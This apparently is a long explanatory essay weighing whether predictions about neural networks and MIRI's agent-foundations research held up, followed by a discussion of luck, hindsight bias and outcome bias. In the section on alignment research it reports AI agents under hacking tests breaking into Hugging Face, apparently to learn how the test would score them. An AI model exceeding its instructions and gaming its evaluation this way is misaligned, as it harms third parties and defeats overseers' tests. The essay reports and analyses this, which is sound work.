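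In a LessWrong discussion from around 2016, one participant said that the latest results had made Yudkowsky look wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. They suggested studying how modern networks generalise, to predict which parts of the alignment problem these networks would make easier or harder. Another doubted that MIRI could influence the field this way, because it had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, and machine-learning researchers would have little reason to trust its judgement.

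That exchange shows a drawback of working on very general theories. Researchers can develop a theory that holds for any machine without learning much about the machines engineers are building, and MIRI's researchers could be right in principle while having little to say to the people who would build AGI. One commenter critical of MIRI's record largely accepts that MIRI chose its research to be more generic than any particular route to AGI, but describes this as a missed opportunity to study neural networks and the neuroscience of human kindness. The same commenter says it was reasonable for at least one team to do MIRI's work, in case the believers in deep learning turned out to be wrong.

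This last remark treats agent foundations as insurance, which can be worthwhile even if the event it covers never happens. The argument supports having one small team do this work, but it would not have supported putting most of the field into it unless the theory was also likely to help with neural networks.

A theory can also apply to every machine but be of little use for any of them. The Löbian obstacle, for example, affects agents that trust only formal proofs. A large language model doesn't rely only on formal proofs, so the obstacle does not directly limit what it can conclude about a successor. Soares and Fallenstein expected similar obstacles elsewhere, but somebody has to demonstrate this for neural networks. If nobody can, MIRI will have lost its bet on a general theory even though its theorems are true.

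### Whether MIRI meant to build AI itself

The steering plan doesn't specify who would build the AI. MIRI might have hoped to persuade other developers to adopt a safer design, or it might have intended to build the AI itself using the theory. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on cryptocurrency and decision theory, argued with Ngo about this in 2026.

Ngo had criticised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, for giving MIRI only $500,000 in 2016. Dai replied that a larger grant would have paid for a small team, possibly with just one philosopher, to try to build a self-improving Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity). Dai took the plan as an example of how bad people, including those at MIRI, are at strategy and philosophy.

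Ngo asked what evidence there was that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai gave three reasons: MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, it had not clearly retracted it until much later as far as he could find, and someone who worked there from 2015 to 2017 had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited machine that would carry out a "pivotal act", an action that would prevent anyone else from destroying the world with AGI. Ngo thought Dai had identified something important but was probably overstating how well the plan summed up MIRI's strategy.

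The evidence for 2013 is good. Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, wrote that year that its founders had started from the premise that creating Friendly AI was the best way to a good outcome, and that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or at least a functional equivalent, creating it. For 2016, Dai relied on the lack of a retraction and on what a former employee told him. Later events give him some support, because in 2017 MIRI began a largely confidential engineering programme seeking new foundations for an alignable AI, with a pivotal act as the goal.

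Another participant found Dai's claim hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's remark that he did his crying in 2015, which the participant took to mean that Yudkowsky had by then given up hope of solving alignment in time. The objection is weak, because someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless may still attempt a long shot, and MIRI's side has described its research in those terms.

Ngo's main defence was that the plan "failed gracefully". It required solving agent foundations before anyone built anything powerful. MIRI never found the theory it needed, so it never reached the dangerous step. Ngo contrasted this with putting large amounts of money and computing power into systems that their makers do not understand. He argued that if the theory had succeeded, MIRI would have understood agency much better by then and would have been less confused about strategy.

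A plan that does little harm when it fails has an advantage that people can recognise in advance. But MIRI would have had to finish the theory before it started building, and if Dai's informant is right, some people there may have been ready to start sooner. The defence is also weaker if the theory succeeds, the case Dai turned to in his answer. A small group would then have had both the means to build a powerful AI and a plan to change the world with it. Understanding agency would presumably have helped the group make the AI do what the group intended, but it would not have given anyone else a say in what that was.

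Wei Dai (2025) had already argued against the plan at more length in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He considered the defence that nobody in 2013 could have known how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy. He accepted that MIRI gave up the plan mainly because of new evidence about the technical difficulty, but maintained that there were good enough arguments against it even without this evidence.

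One commenter on Dai's essay remembered MIRI's case for the plan differently. In this account, MIRI claimed that the plan was very bad but every alternative was worse. Even a technically successful project would leave its key staff in a position to take enormous power, and would expose the world to a risk most people had not accepted. The commenter thought these problems were unavoidable, because if one group waited for everyone's agreement, another would build the machine first. A second commenter thought somebody might have been able to tell well in advance that the technical problem was too hard. If so, new evidence would not entirely excuse MIRI for having tried.

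### Agent foundations and present neural networks

Engineers have now built powerful neural networks, so the remaining case for agent foundations is Ngo's argument that it can help with them. He has a personal stake in the argument because he took up agent foundations about two years before the exchange with Dai, after largely dismissing it during his first five years in AI safety.

Richard Ngo expects a successful theory to resemble expected utility theory, which holds that a rational agent chooses the option with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. That theory changed how many people think about all kinds of decisions. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he also describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", meaning that they apply to agents of different sizes. Evidence from economics, sociology and politics could then improve technical work on alignment.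 If he is right, it would not matter much that MIRI's idealised agents look nothing like neural networks, because the same principles would apply to firms and governments, which don't look like neural networks either.

One sceptic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. The sceptic expected any such theory to need wildly unrealistic assumptions, and thought studying human intelligence seemed more relevant. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about living things before Darwin. A subject that nobody understands looks messy whether or not a simple theory of it exists. This is a good reason not to dismiss the research, but it gives little reason to expect success, because Newton and Darwin are famous for finding simple theories, and a list of such people leaves out everyone who looked for one and found nothing.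 Ngo accepts that some fields have resisted this kind of simplification.

One plausible example of theory that already bears on neural networks is the idea, now a worry among researchers, that a trained network may acquire goals that differ from the objective its developers trained it on. Ngo counts this idea among the most important insights of the early online community around Yudkowsky, and another participant traced current research on deception in AI systems mainly to theoretical work. It is less clear that agent foundations deserves the credit. The same participant said that these topics were not fully part of agent foundations, and the basic idea does not need the mathematics of self-reference that took up so much of MIRI's effort. The employee in the fundraiser discussion claimed more, calling the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" whose ideas have become basic to discussions of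 agency across AI, but named no examples.

Even a useful theory might speed up AI capabilities. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes the alignment community's plan as advancing alignment faster than it advanced capabilities. Some participants in the 2026 discussion doubted that agent foundations would do this. One suggested that expected utility theory had helped give researchers the concept of reward, and so had probably sped up reinforcement learning. Ngo said he had intuitions about why theory would favour alignment, but acknowledged that he had not yet made the argument.

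Another participant thought theory often has to wait for engineering, since commercial steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Somebody else pointed out that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research on heat, but agreed that the science had needed the machines. If the same is true of intelligence, the success of deep learning could help agent foundations by giving theorists something to measure.

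The bluntest doubts came from a contributor to agent foundations who is credited with the main result in one of the field's better-known papers, on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. This person saw little connection between the field and the alignment of the systems companies are now developing, and described agent foundations as "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. That counts for more than an outsider's scepticism, because contributors usually have reason to exaggerate the importance of their work. It is still one opinion, and it concerns present systems, while Ngo hopes for a theory that does not exist yet. His case would be much stronger if he could point to a result from agent foundations that had changed how engineers train or test a neural network.

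## Has the prosaic bet come true?

Ngo expects developers to build AGI out of neural networks, so he hopes agent foundations will help align them. Christiano's 2016 prediction was also about AGI, and nobody can check it directly yet because informed people disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. Ngo considers the prediction vindicated, but in *What just happened?* he says only that the field is now much closer to AGI. He adds that Amodei and Jan Leike, two early believers in scaling, were "literally wrong" to expect AGI by now.

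The outcome available as evidence in October 2026 is therefore more limited. Scaled-up neural networks are the most general and capable AI systems anyone has built, they are still improving quickly, and no rival approach comes close.

### What the networks can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth, but the rise is still about fiftyfold. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure longer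 lengths.

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), written by an OpenAI researcher, cites METR's graph and the growth of AI revenue as signs that capabilities are still improving exponentially. It also suggests that the curve may have begun to bend upward because AI is speeding up its own development.

METR's tasks are mostly well-specified problems in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, where a program can check the answer. One sceptical reader of Ngo's retrospective compared graphs like METR's to a record of solar panels becoming more efficient, which shows that the panels will produce more electricity but says little about what else they might do. The comparison is a bit unfair, since writing software involves planning, reading and explaining as well as coding. But METR's graph can't show that the same growth extends to work where success is hard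 to define.

### Who still doubts it

Yann LeCun, who helped develop neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thinks large language models will not reach human-level intelligence. In 2024 he was still saying they could not solve problems outside their training. More recently he has defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks without prior training, and argued that human-level AI will need data from the real world.

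The 2024 claim is hard to defend now. A model that spends hours writing and repairing an unfamiliar program is almost certainly doing something that was not in its training data, unless all programs count as the same problem. LeCun's definition is stronger because it concerns how efficiently a system learns. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, whereas a language model needs more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. But a system that learns inefficiently might still learn to do most intellectual work. Most people would then call it AGI, even if it wasn't intelligent in LeCun's sense.

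DeepMind had a similar argument about real-world data around 2020. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought that language was of limited value to a machine with no experience of the things words refer to. Geoffrey Irving, who had just arrived from OpenAI, replied that language contains the knowledge of people who do have that experience. DeepMind went on to build large language models, and Hassabis later admitted that he had expected one of their training methods to fail because it seemed too easy. Irving's reply works well for anything people write down, though less well for a skill such as judging by touch whether a screw is about to strip. AGI in the sense used here doesn't require such skills, because it needs only intellectual abilities.

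The systems LeCun would build instead of language models are also neural networks, which would learn to predict what happens in the physical world. If he is right, language models will stall, but AGI could still come from deep learning.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for many years that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data, and that developers should combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. Critics usually reply that each generation of models has handled cases that the previous one could not. Marcus can answer that developers now let their models run computer code, which is symbolic reasoning, and in a 2025 essay he argued that the success of such systems supports his view.

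The broadest evidence of doubt is a survey in a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of the researchers who answered, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is older than most of the progress described above, and some respondents may since have changed their minds. A bigger limitation is that the question didn't distinguish researchers who thought neural networks needed one more good idea to reach AGI from those who thought neural networks were a dead end, since both would have answered "unlikely".

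### Two readings of "prosaic"

Whether that extra idea would spoil Christiano's prediction depends on what "prosaic" excludes. Two readings are plausible:

- On the strict reading, people build AGI with the methods they had in 2016, adding only computing power, data and tuning.
- On the loose reading, people build AGI out of neural networks and may invent many things along the way, as long as none of them amounts to a new understanding of intelligence.

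Later writers have used both the strict and the loose reading. According to one popular explanation, prosaic alignment assumes that existing techniques will produce AGI "if scaled far enough", which is close to the strict reading. Ngo uses the loose one when he writes that, compared with earlier methods, the whole field of deep learning is in a sense a prosaic approach to AGI. He treats the belief that deep learning would scale up easily as an additional claim, which took longer to spread.

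The transformer is an obvious test case. Researchers at Google published this network design in June 2017, seven months after Christiano's essay, and nearly all large language models use it. It lets each piece of a text draw directly on the others, and it suits chips that do many calculations at once. Nobody could have scaled up a transformer in 2016, so the strict reading fails if a new architecture counts as a new method. But Christiano's essay lists "model architectures" among the details people would learn while building prosaic AGI, so his prediction allowed for a better architecture.

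Reinforcement learning on reasoning is a less clear case. From about 2024, developers trained language models to write out long chains of intermediate steps, and rewarded them when the final answer passed a check. Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, but having a model write out its reasoning was newer. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a member of a research group in Prague recalls a retreat in early 2023 where the group discussed how much language models were limited by having nowhere to write out intermediate steps. The group also thought it obvious that people would build software around a model to turn it into an agent. It published neither idea, to avoid speeding up AI.

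If these ideas were obvious in 2023, they probably required no deep discovery about intelligence. This gives the loose reading only limited support, because people who had used capable language models could see what the models lacked, and nobody in 2016 had that advantage.

Tool-using agents fit the loose reading of the bet most easily. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out in a browser or on a computer, and the result goes back to the model as text. This is clever engineering, but few people would call it a theory of how minds work. Marcus would object that the ordinary software supplies exactly what the network lacked.

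Christiano thought that a superhuman prosaic system would most likely come from reinforcement learning, because extending other methods that far would require new ideas. Language models instead acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text that people wrote, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. This is the largest departure from his picture, though people discuss it less. Either this combination is close enough to what he described, or text prediction went further than he expected without a new idea, or somebody had the new idea. The second explanation seems the most likely, since predicting the next word was already a standard exercise in 2016. If so, his mistake about the method makes his general prediction look better.

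Christiano also expected that what people learned while building prosaic AGI would not fundamentally change the alignment problem. This may have been too pessimistic. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes how its author's worry has declined over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, and explains why some earlier concerns don't apply to such models. If this is right, alignment researchers learned something important from the choice to train models on text prediction.

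In a December 2025 discussion of terminology, one participant pointed out another weakness of the word "prosaic", which is that every technique becomes prosaic once it stops being new. Another suggested, perhaps half-jokingly, attaching a date, as in "2025!Prosaic AI". This would solve the problem, because a prediction that advanced AI will be "prosaic as of November 2016" can turn out to be wrong. Without a date, a supporter can claim that each successful invention was prosaic all along.

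An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the credit a forecaster deserves. Suppose that in 2016, 20 out of 100 informed researchers would have accepted the strict prediction that scaling alone is enough, and that 60, including those 20, would have accepted the loose one, which allows for several inventions. Someone who predicts "prosaic AGI" without choosing a reading can claim to be right in either case. If scaling alone is enough, they were right when 80 of the researchers were wrong. If it takes several inventions, they were right only on the loose reading, which just 40 would have rejected. It would be a mistake to give them as much credit in the second case as in the first.

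Christiano allowed for new architectures, so critics would be cheating in the other direction if they called every improvement since 2016 a qualitatively new idea. The loose reading is fairer, though it makes the prediction less remarkable. On that reading the prediction is well on its way to coming true, while on the strict reading it is on its way to failing, because the systems closest to AGI already depend on later inventions.

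### The argument over the research

In August 2026, Ngo and his readers argued about whether the alignment research based on this prediction had succeeded. One commenter wrote that events had "resoundingly vindicated" the worldview of Amodei and Christiano, though it was probably still subtly flawed. Ngo accepts the forecast but not the research strategy, and he accused alignment researchers of doing much of the work that made AI more capable.

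Much of Ngo's evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, DeepMind for a chatbot called Sparrow, and Anthropic for the assistant that preceded Claude. He argues that someone with enough foresight who wanted only to make AI more capable would have done almost the same work. He quotes Hassabis as saying that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

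Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo replied that raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion that OpenAI had trained on example answers. That would make human feedback worth more than a hundredfold increase in size. But Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please the raters, so the comparison probably favours it. Ngo conceded in the comments that this might greatly reduce the figure, but maintained that Christiano should have discussed the result.

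Ngo's other examples concern how researchers justified their projects. A colleague at OpenAI told him that WebGPT, a model that could search the web, was alignment research because a model that can look things up would be more honest. A researcher from the team later described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Anthropic's first paper presented its language assistant as a laboratory for alignment, although the company had to build the assistant before it could align it.

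Christiano should not get the blame for all of this. Ngo himself says that Christiano opposed the decision to scale up GPT-2, while Amodei favoured it. The phrase "the Amodei and Christiano worldview" obscures that disagreement. Two people can both expect neural networks to become powerful and still disagree about whether to build bigger ones.

Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified human feedback as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on work too complicated for them to judge unaided. In Irving's version, two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step "never came", and that Anthropic has instead handed more and more of the supervision to AI systems.

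Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the first step. If researchers tried debate before they understood plain human feedback, and it worked, they couldn't tell whether the debate had helped or whether the human ratings alone had produced the result. He also thought that progress in alignment was bound to make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. For example, customers and safety researchers want the same fix for an assistant that ignores instructions. Ngo therefore has to show that alignment work did more harm than good, not just that it helped to sell AI.

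Marks listed some benefits. Current models could cause a great deal of havoc but mostly don't. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also useful for tasks that no program can grade, including some research on alignment. Marks has an obvious interest in the answer and said so. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought that mostly "we 'got lucky'", and was wary of inferring a good strategy from a good result.

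Measurements of alignment don't resolve this. According to Windows on Theory, more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, such as how well they comply with their developers' written specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Another reader of Ngo's post reported testing a range of safety benchmarks and finding that scores on about half rose closely with general capability. A model that understands instructions better will score higher on following them, even if nobody has made progress on the harder problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors.

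The commenter who spoke of vindication had different evidence in mind. They thought interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and other technical safety research had become surprisingly good in the last two or three years, and their examples included mathematical theories of how networks learn and of what an agent is. Ngo replied that nobody had promoted these as prosaic alignment, that none required hands-on work with language models, and that he would count at least two as agent foundations. The commenter had already said they were not ready for use in actual AI systems. These examples do little to support the prosaic strategy, even if the research is excellent.

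Ngo also found it bizarre to praise technical safety after the year's hacking incidents. *AI 183 pre post mortem*, a newsletter issue from late August, introduces OpenAI's report on the most serious one. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that their actions seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test would score them.

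The incident is strong evidence that existing training does not reliably keep capable agents within their instructions, but weaker evidence that no machine learning method could. It also fits Christiano's 2016 warning that people might build powerful systems with ordinary machine learning before they knew how to align them, which supports having prioritised the problem. The commenter accepted that the incidents showed a problem with current AI, and probably with the companies' culture.

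The hardest part of the dispute is what would have happened without the alignment researchers. One reader guessed that they had brought advanced AI forward by two to four years at most. In the discussion under *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sceptic writing as an outsider can't name a particular breakthrough in alignment and suspects that any company trying to make a reliable product would have had strong reasons to do similar research anyway. If so, the researchers deserve less blame for speeding up AI and less credit for making it safer. Ngo objects that "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse when safety-minded researchers helped to build the early chatbots at all three leading companies, since each group could point to the others.

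Ngo's objection is good against the individual excuse, but it doesn't establish when a company without such researchers would have built a chatbot, or how safe it would have been. He says himself that nobody can reliably work out such alternatives, so his verdict on the strategy relies heavily on his view that people were rationalising, which is hard to test from outside. We can say with more confidence that human feedback made models more useful and better behaved in ordinary use, and that the larger problem remains. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* offers a rough guess that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done and not on track to finish in time.

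| Claim | Status in October 2026 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled neural networks become the most capable general AI systems | Met | Already settled for now, though another approach could overtake them |
| AGI comes from neural networks without a new understanding of intelligence (loose reading) | Partly met | A neural network that most informed people accept as AGI, or a long stall that another approach ends |
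| AGI comes from the methods of 2016, with only more computing power, data and tuning (strict reading) | Open, but likely to fail | AGI built without transformers or other later inventions |
| Prosaic AGI deserved the largest share of alignment research | Open | Better estimates of how much early work helped, compared with the alternatives |
| Methods developed on existing machine learning will align prosaic AGI | Partly met in ordinary use, open for systems that people can't supervise unaided | Reliable supervision of AI on work that people can't check, or a strong argument that it is impossible |
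| Prosaic alignment research advanced alignment more than capabilities | Open | A credible estimate of what companies would have built without it |

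## Good decisions, good outcomes and kinds of luck

People may have been right about neural networks despite reasoning badly, or wrong despite reasoning well, so their reasoning has to be judged separately from the result.

### Four combinations

A decision is good ex ante if it is the best choice given what the person values and the evidence they had or could reasonably have obtained. Its outcome is good if things then go well. Suppose a hillwalker checks an accurate weather forecast before deciding whether to climb a mountain where a storm would be dangerous.

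| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | The forecast gives a 2 per cent chance of a storm. She climbs, and the day stays dry. | The forecast gives a 2 per cent chance of a storm. She climbs, and a storm catches her. |
| Unsound reasoning | The forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of a storm. She climbs because she feels lucky, and the day stays dry. | The forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of a storm. She climbs because she feels lucky, and a storm catches her. |

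Outcome luck is the part of a result that the quality of the decision does not explain. If 50 walkers climb on different days, each with a 2 per cent chance of a storm, about one of them will meet a storm, despite having made the same decision as the other 49. If 50 climb when the chance is 60 per cent, about 20 will come home dry. Somebody who met only the one unlucky walker and the 20 lucky ones would think the reckless decision was the better one.

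The phrase "could reasonably have obtained" matters because a walker who never looks at the forecast can truthfully say she had no evidence of a storm, even though she could have found some in a minute.

### Clifford's shipowner

The best-known example of such neglect comes from William Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. Clifford, an English mathematician, imagines a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. The owner wonders whether to pay for an expensive overhaul. He then tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages and that Providence will protect the families on board, until he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance.

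Clifford holds the owner responsible for the deaths because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe the ship was safe. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship was sound and completed this voyage and many more. In Clifford's view the owner is just as guilty, and "he would only have been not found out". The owner did have some evidence, since a ship that has survived many storms is probably not a wreck. But he used it to dismiss a doubt that an inspection could have settled, and he would have talked himself into the same belief about a rotten ship.

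A second story in the essay is closer to the dispute over AI safety. Agitators on an island, without making a fair inquiry, accuse members of a religious group of stealing children from their families. A commission finds the accused innocent. Clifford then supposes that a better investigation had proved them guilty. The agitators would say they had been right all along and that people should believe them next time. People might well do so, although the agitators had shown only that they were willing to make accusations without checking. Anyone who wants to defer to the people who were right about deep learning has to show that those people, unlike the agitators, had good grounds for their view.

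Clifford concludes that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, but he also says that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, because acting is how we get more evidence. This matters for research, where people have to choose a direction long before the evidence is in. Christiano could defend his bet on a modest probability this way, and MIRI could defend its long shot. By Clifford's standard, it matters more whether each group examined the doubts about its own programme or found ways to dismiss them.

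### Luck in what people believe

The shipowner whose ship arrives has a true belief that he did nothing to deserve. This is epistemic luck, which means holding a true belief on grounds that could easily have led to a false one. A person can have epistemic luck without outcome luck, and vice versa. A gambler who knows the odds on a fair roulette wheel and wins has outcome luck but not epistemic luck. A traveller who reads the right time off a stopped clock has epistemic luck, even if she then misses her train because it leaves early.

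Philosophers have studied epistemic luck closely since 1963, when Edmund Gettier's paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* challenged the common assumption that it is. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket too. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but few people would say that he knew it, because his reasons had nothing to do with what made it true.

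A prediction about AI can come true partly by coincidence, even if the argument for it was reasonable. Suppose a researcher in 2005 argued carefully that neural networks would win out because they copy the brain. If the networks that later won out had little in common with brains, the prediction would be correct, but not for the reason the researcher gave. Gwern's account of Shane Legg's enthusiasm for neuroscience describes a case of this kind.

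The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whose book *Epistemic Luck* appeared in 2005, argues that some luck doesn't prevent knowledge. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips for a second and a passer-by recognises her neighbour. She was lucky to be looking at that moment, but she saw his face so clearly that she could hardly be wrong about who he is, so she knows who robbed the bank. Pritchard calls this evidential luck, because she was lucky to have the evidence.

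The traveller with the stopped clock has what Pritchard calls veritic luck, from the Latin for "true". The same reading could easily have given her a false belief, and would have if she had looked ten minutes later. A belief that is true through this kind of luck is not knowledge. The test is to keep the person's evidence and way of forming the belief fixed, imagine slightly different circumstances, and ask whether the belief would often be false.

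Two hypothetical researchers both said in 2016 that deep learning would produce the most capable AI systems. One had joined a university group years earlier because it was close to home, and the group happened to train neural networks. She saw the networks improve as her colleagues made them larger, and she learned which problems went away and which didn't. If she had lived in another city, she might have spent those years on hand-coded logic and seen none of this. Her luck seems to be evidential, and it does not make her judgement less sound.

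That verdict depends on how she would have reacted to disappointing results. If she would have been just as enthusiastic about whatever her group was doing, her real method was to believe in her employer's approach, which would have misled her at most other laboratories. Where she worked would then have determined her conclusion, not just the evidence she saw. A useful sign is whether she ever lost faith in something her group was working on.

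The other researcher backed deep learning because it was fashionable. In the early 1980s the same habit would have led him to expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from specialists, which attracted a lot of money and then fell out of favour. He has veritic luck if he would have followed a mistaken fashion just as readily. Clifford quotes John Milton's line that a man can be "a heretic in the truth" if he believes something only because his pastor says so, and this description fits the researcher.

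The follower can be partly defended, however, because fashions in engineering aren't random. If his colleagues took up deep learning because it was doing better on tests, he was relying on their evidence at second hand, which is how most people get most of their scientific knowledge. Clifford's reply to somebody who is too busy to study a question is "Then he should have no time to believe." But Pritchard's test allows the follower to have knowledge if the people he follows are reliable and he would have noticed if they weren't. Several fashions in AI have ended in disappointment, which suggests that following them was not very reliable over periods as long as a decade or two.

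Pritchard's test has a problem if deep learning was bound to succeed, because the follower's belief could not then easily have been false, however silly his reasons. The same problem arises for someone who accepts a mathematical theorem on a coin toss, since a theorem is true in all circumstances. In later work Pritchard answers it by asking whether the same way of forming beliefs could easily have produced a different belief that was false. In both cases it could have, since the coin could have landed the other way and the fashion could have been different. So even proof that deep learning was inevitable would not make the follower a good forecaster.

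The researcher who learned about neural networks by accident had evidential luck. She deserves to be taken seriously about neural networks, but her luck is no reason to expect that she will have equally good evidence on the next question, such as whether governments will regulate AI effectively. Someone who looked for the best evidence in 2010, and moved to another laboratory to get it, has shown a habit that could help with later questions too.

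### How people remember uncertainty

To decide which of these descriptions fits a real person, we need to know how things looked before the result, and people are bad at reconstructing this. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the 1975 paper that first demonstrated it experimentally.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible results. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence that gave one of the four results as the true one, falsely in most cases. All of them then estimated how probable each result had been, based on the passage.

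One group of students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. In all 24 comparisons Fischhoff made across several events, students gave a higher probability to a result they had been told about, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told the result also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", and students who thought the British had won considered this much more relevant than the others did.

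This experiment doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake, because a student who hears that the British won might reasonably conclude that mountain warfare suited them better than the passage suggests. So Fischhoff ran a second experiment in which he told students a result and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for the reported result were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who hadn't heard the result, and the difference was 8.7 points.

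Anyone who now tries to say what a sensible person would have thought about neural networks in 2016 is attempting the task in the third experiment, and Christiano attempted something similar when he guessed what someone in 1990 could have predicted. The 8.7-point bias among students reading about Gurkhas may not apply to an expert thinking about his own field, but a bias of that size would account for nearly half of his upper figure of 20 per cent and most of his lower figure of 10.

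People also misremember their own predictions. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. Much of the evidence about what AI researchers expected before 2016 comes from memories far older than six months.

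Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60, measured as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.60 means that a random person who knows the result will give it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

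Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12, or about 53 per cent on the same scale. A database entry on replications of Fischhoff (1975) also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024), but its title and result are so similar to those of Seda and colleagues that it may be the same study. The bias has appeared in many experiments with other designs, so these failures are better evidence about its size in this task than about whether it exists.

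The usual remedy for hindsight bias is to write predictions down in advance. Scientists do this when they preregister a study by recording its hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed afterwards. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that their answers had almost no correlation (−0.01) with whether they had preregistered. Blank and colleagues suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is. However, people chose whether to preregister, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Even if preregistration doesn't reduce the bias, a written prediction lets other people check a claim of foresight.

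Some hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. In a 2023 experiment described in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues found the bias even when people learned the true values of other objects in the same domain but not of the ones they had judged. The same people also made better estimates for new objects. A researcher who has learned a lot from the success of deep learning may therefore be good at predicting what neural networks will do next but still misjudge what anyone could have known in 2016.

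### Judging a choice by its result

Hindsight bias changes how probable a result seems to have been. Outcome bias is a separate mistake, in which people know the probabilities and still think better of a decision because it turned out well. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated it by telling participants everything the decision-maker knew.

One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions, from −3 for inexcusably wrong to 3 for clearly right. The same decision got an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

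Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no, but on average these seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight wrongly said they had not taken outcomes into account.

Participants who judge a medical decision by its outcome might suspect that the physician overlooked something about the patient. Baron and Hershey removed this possibility by using bets on a fair roulette wheel, since nobody can reason better or worse about where it will stop. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

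The outcome of the option a person turned down also affected the ratings. When the man took the $200, participants rated his decision 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, though he had $200 either way. People may judge MIRI's choice of research unfairly in the same way, thinking worse of it simply because the approach MIRI passed over did so well.

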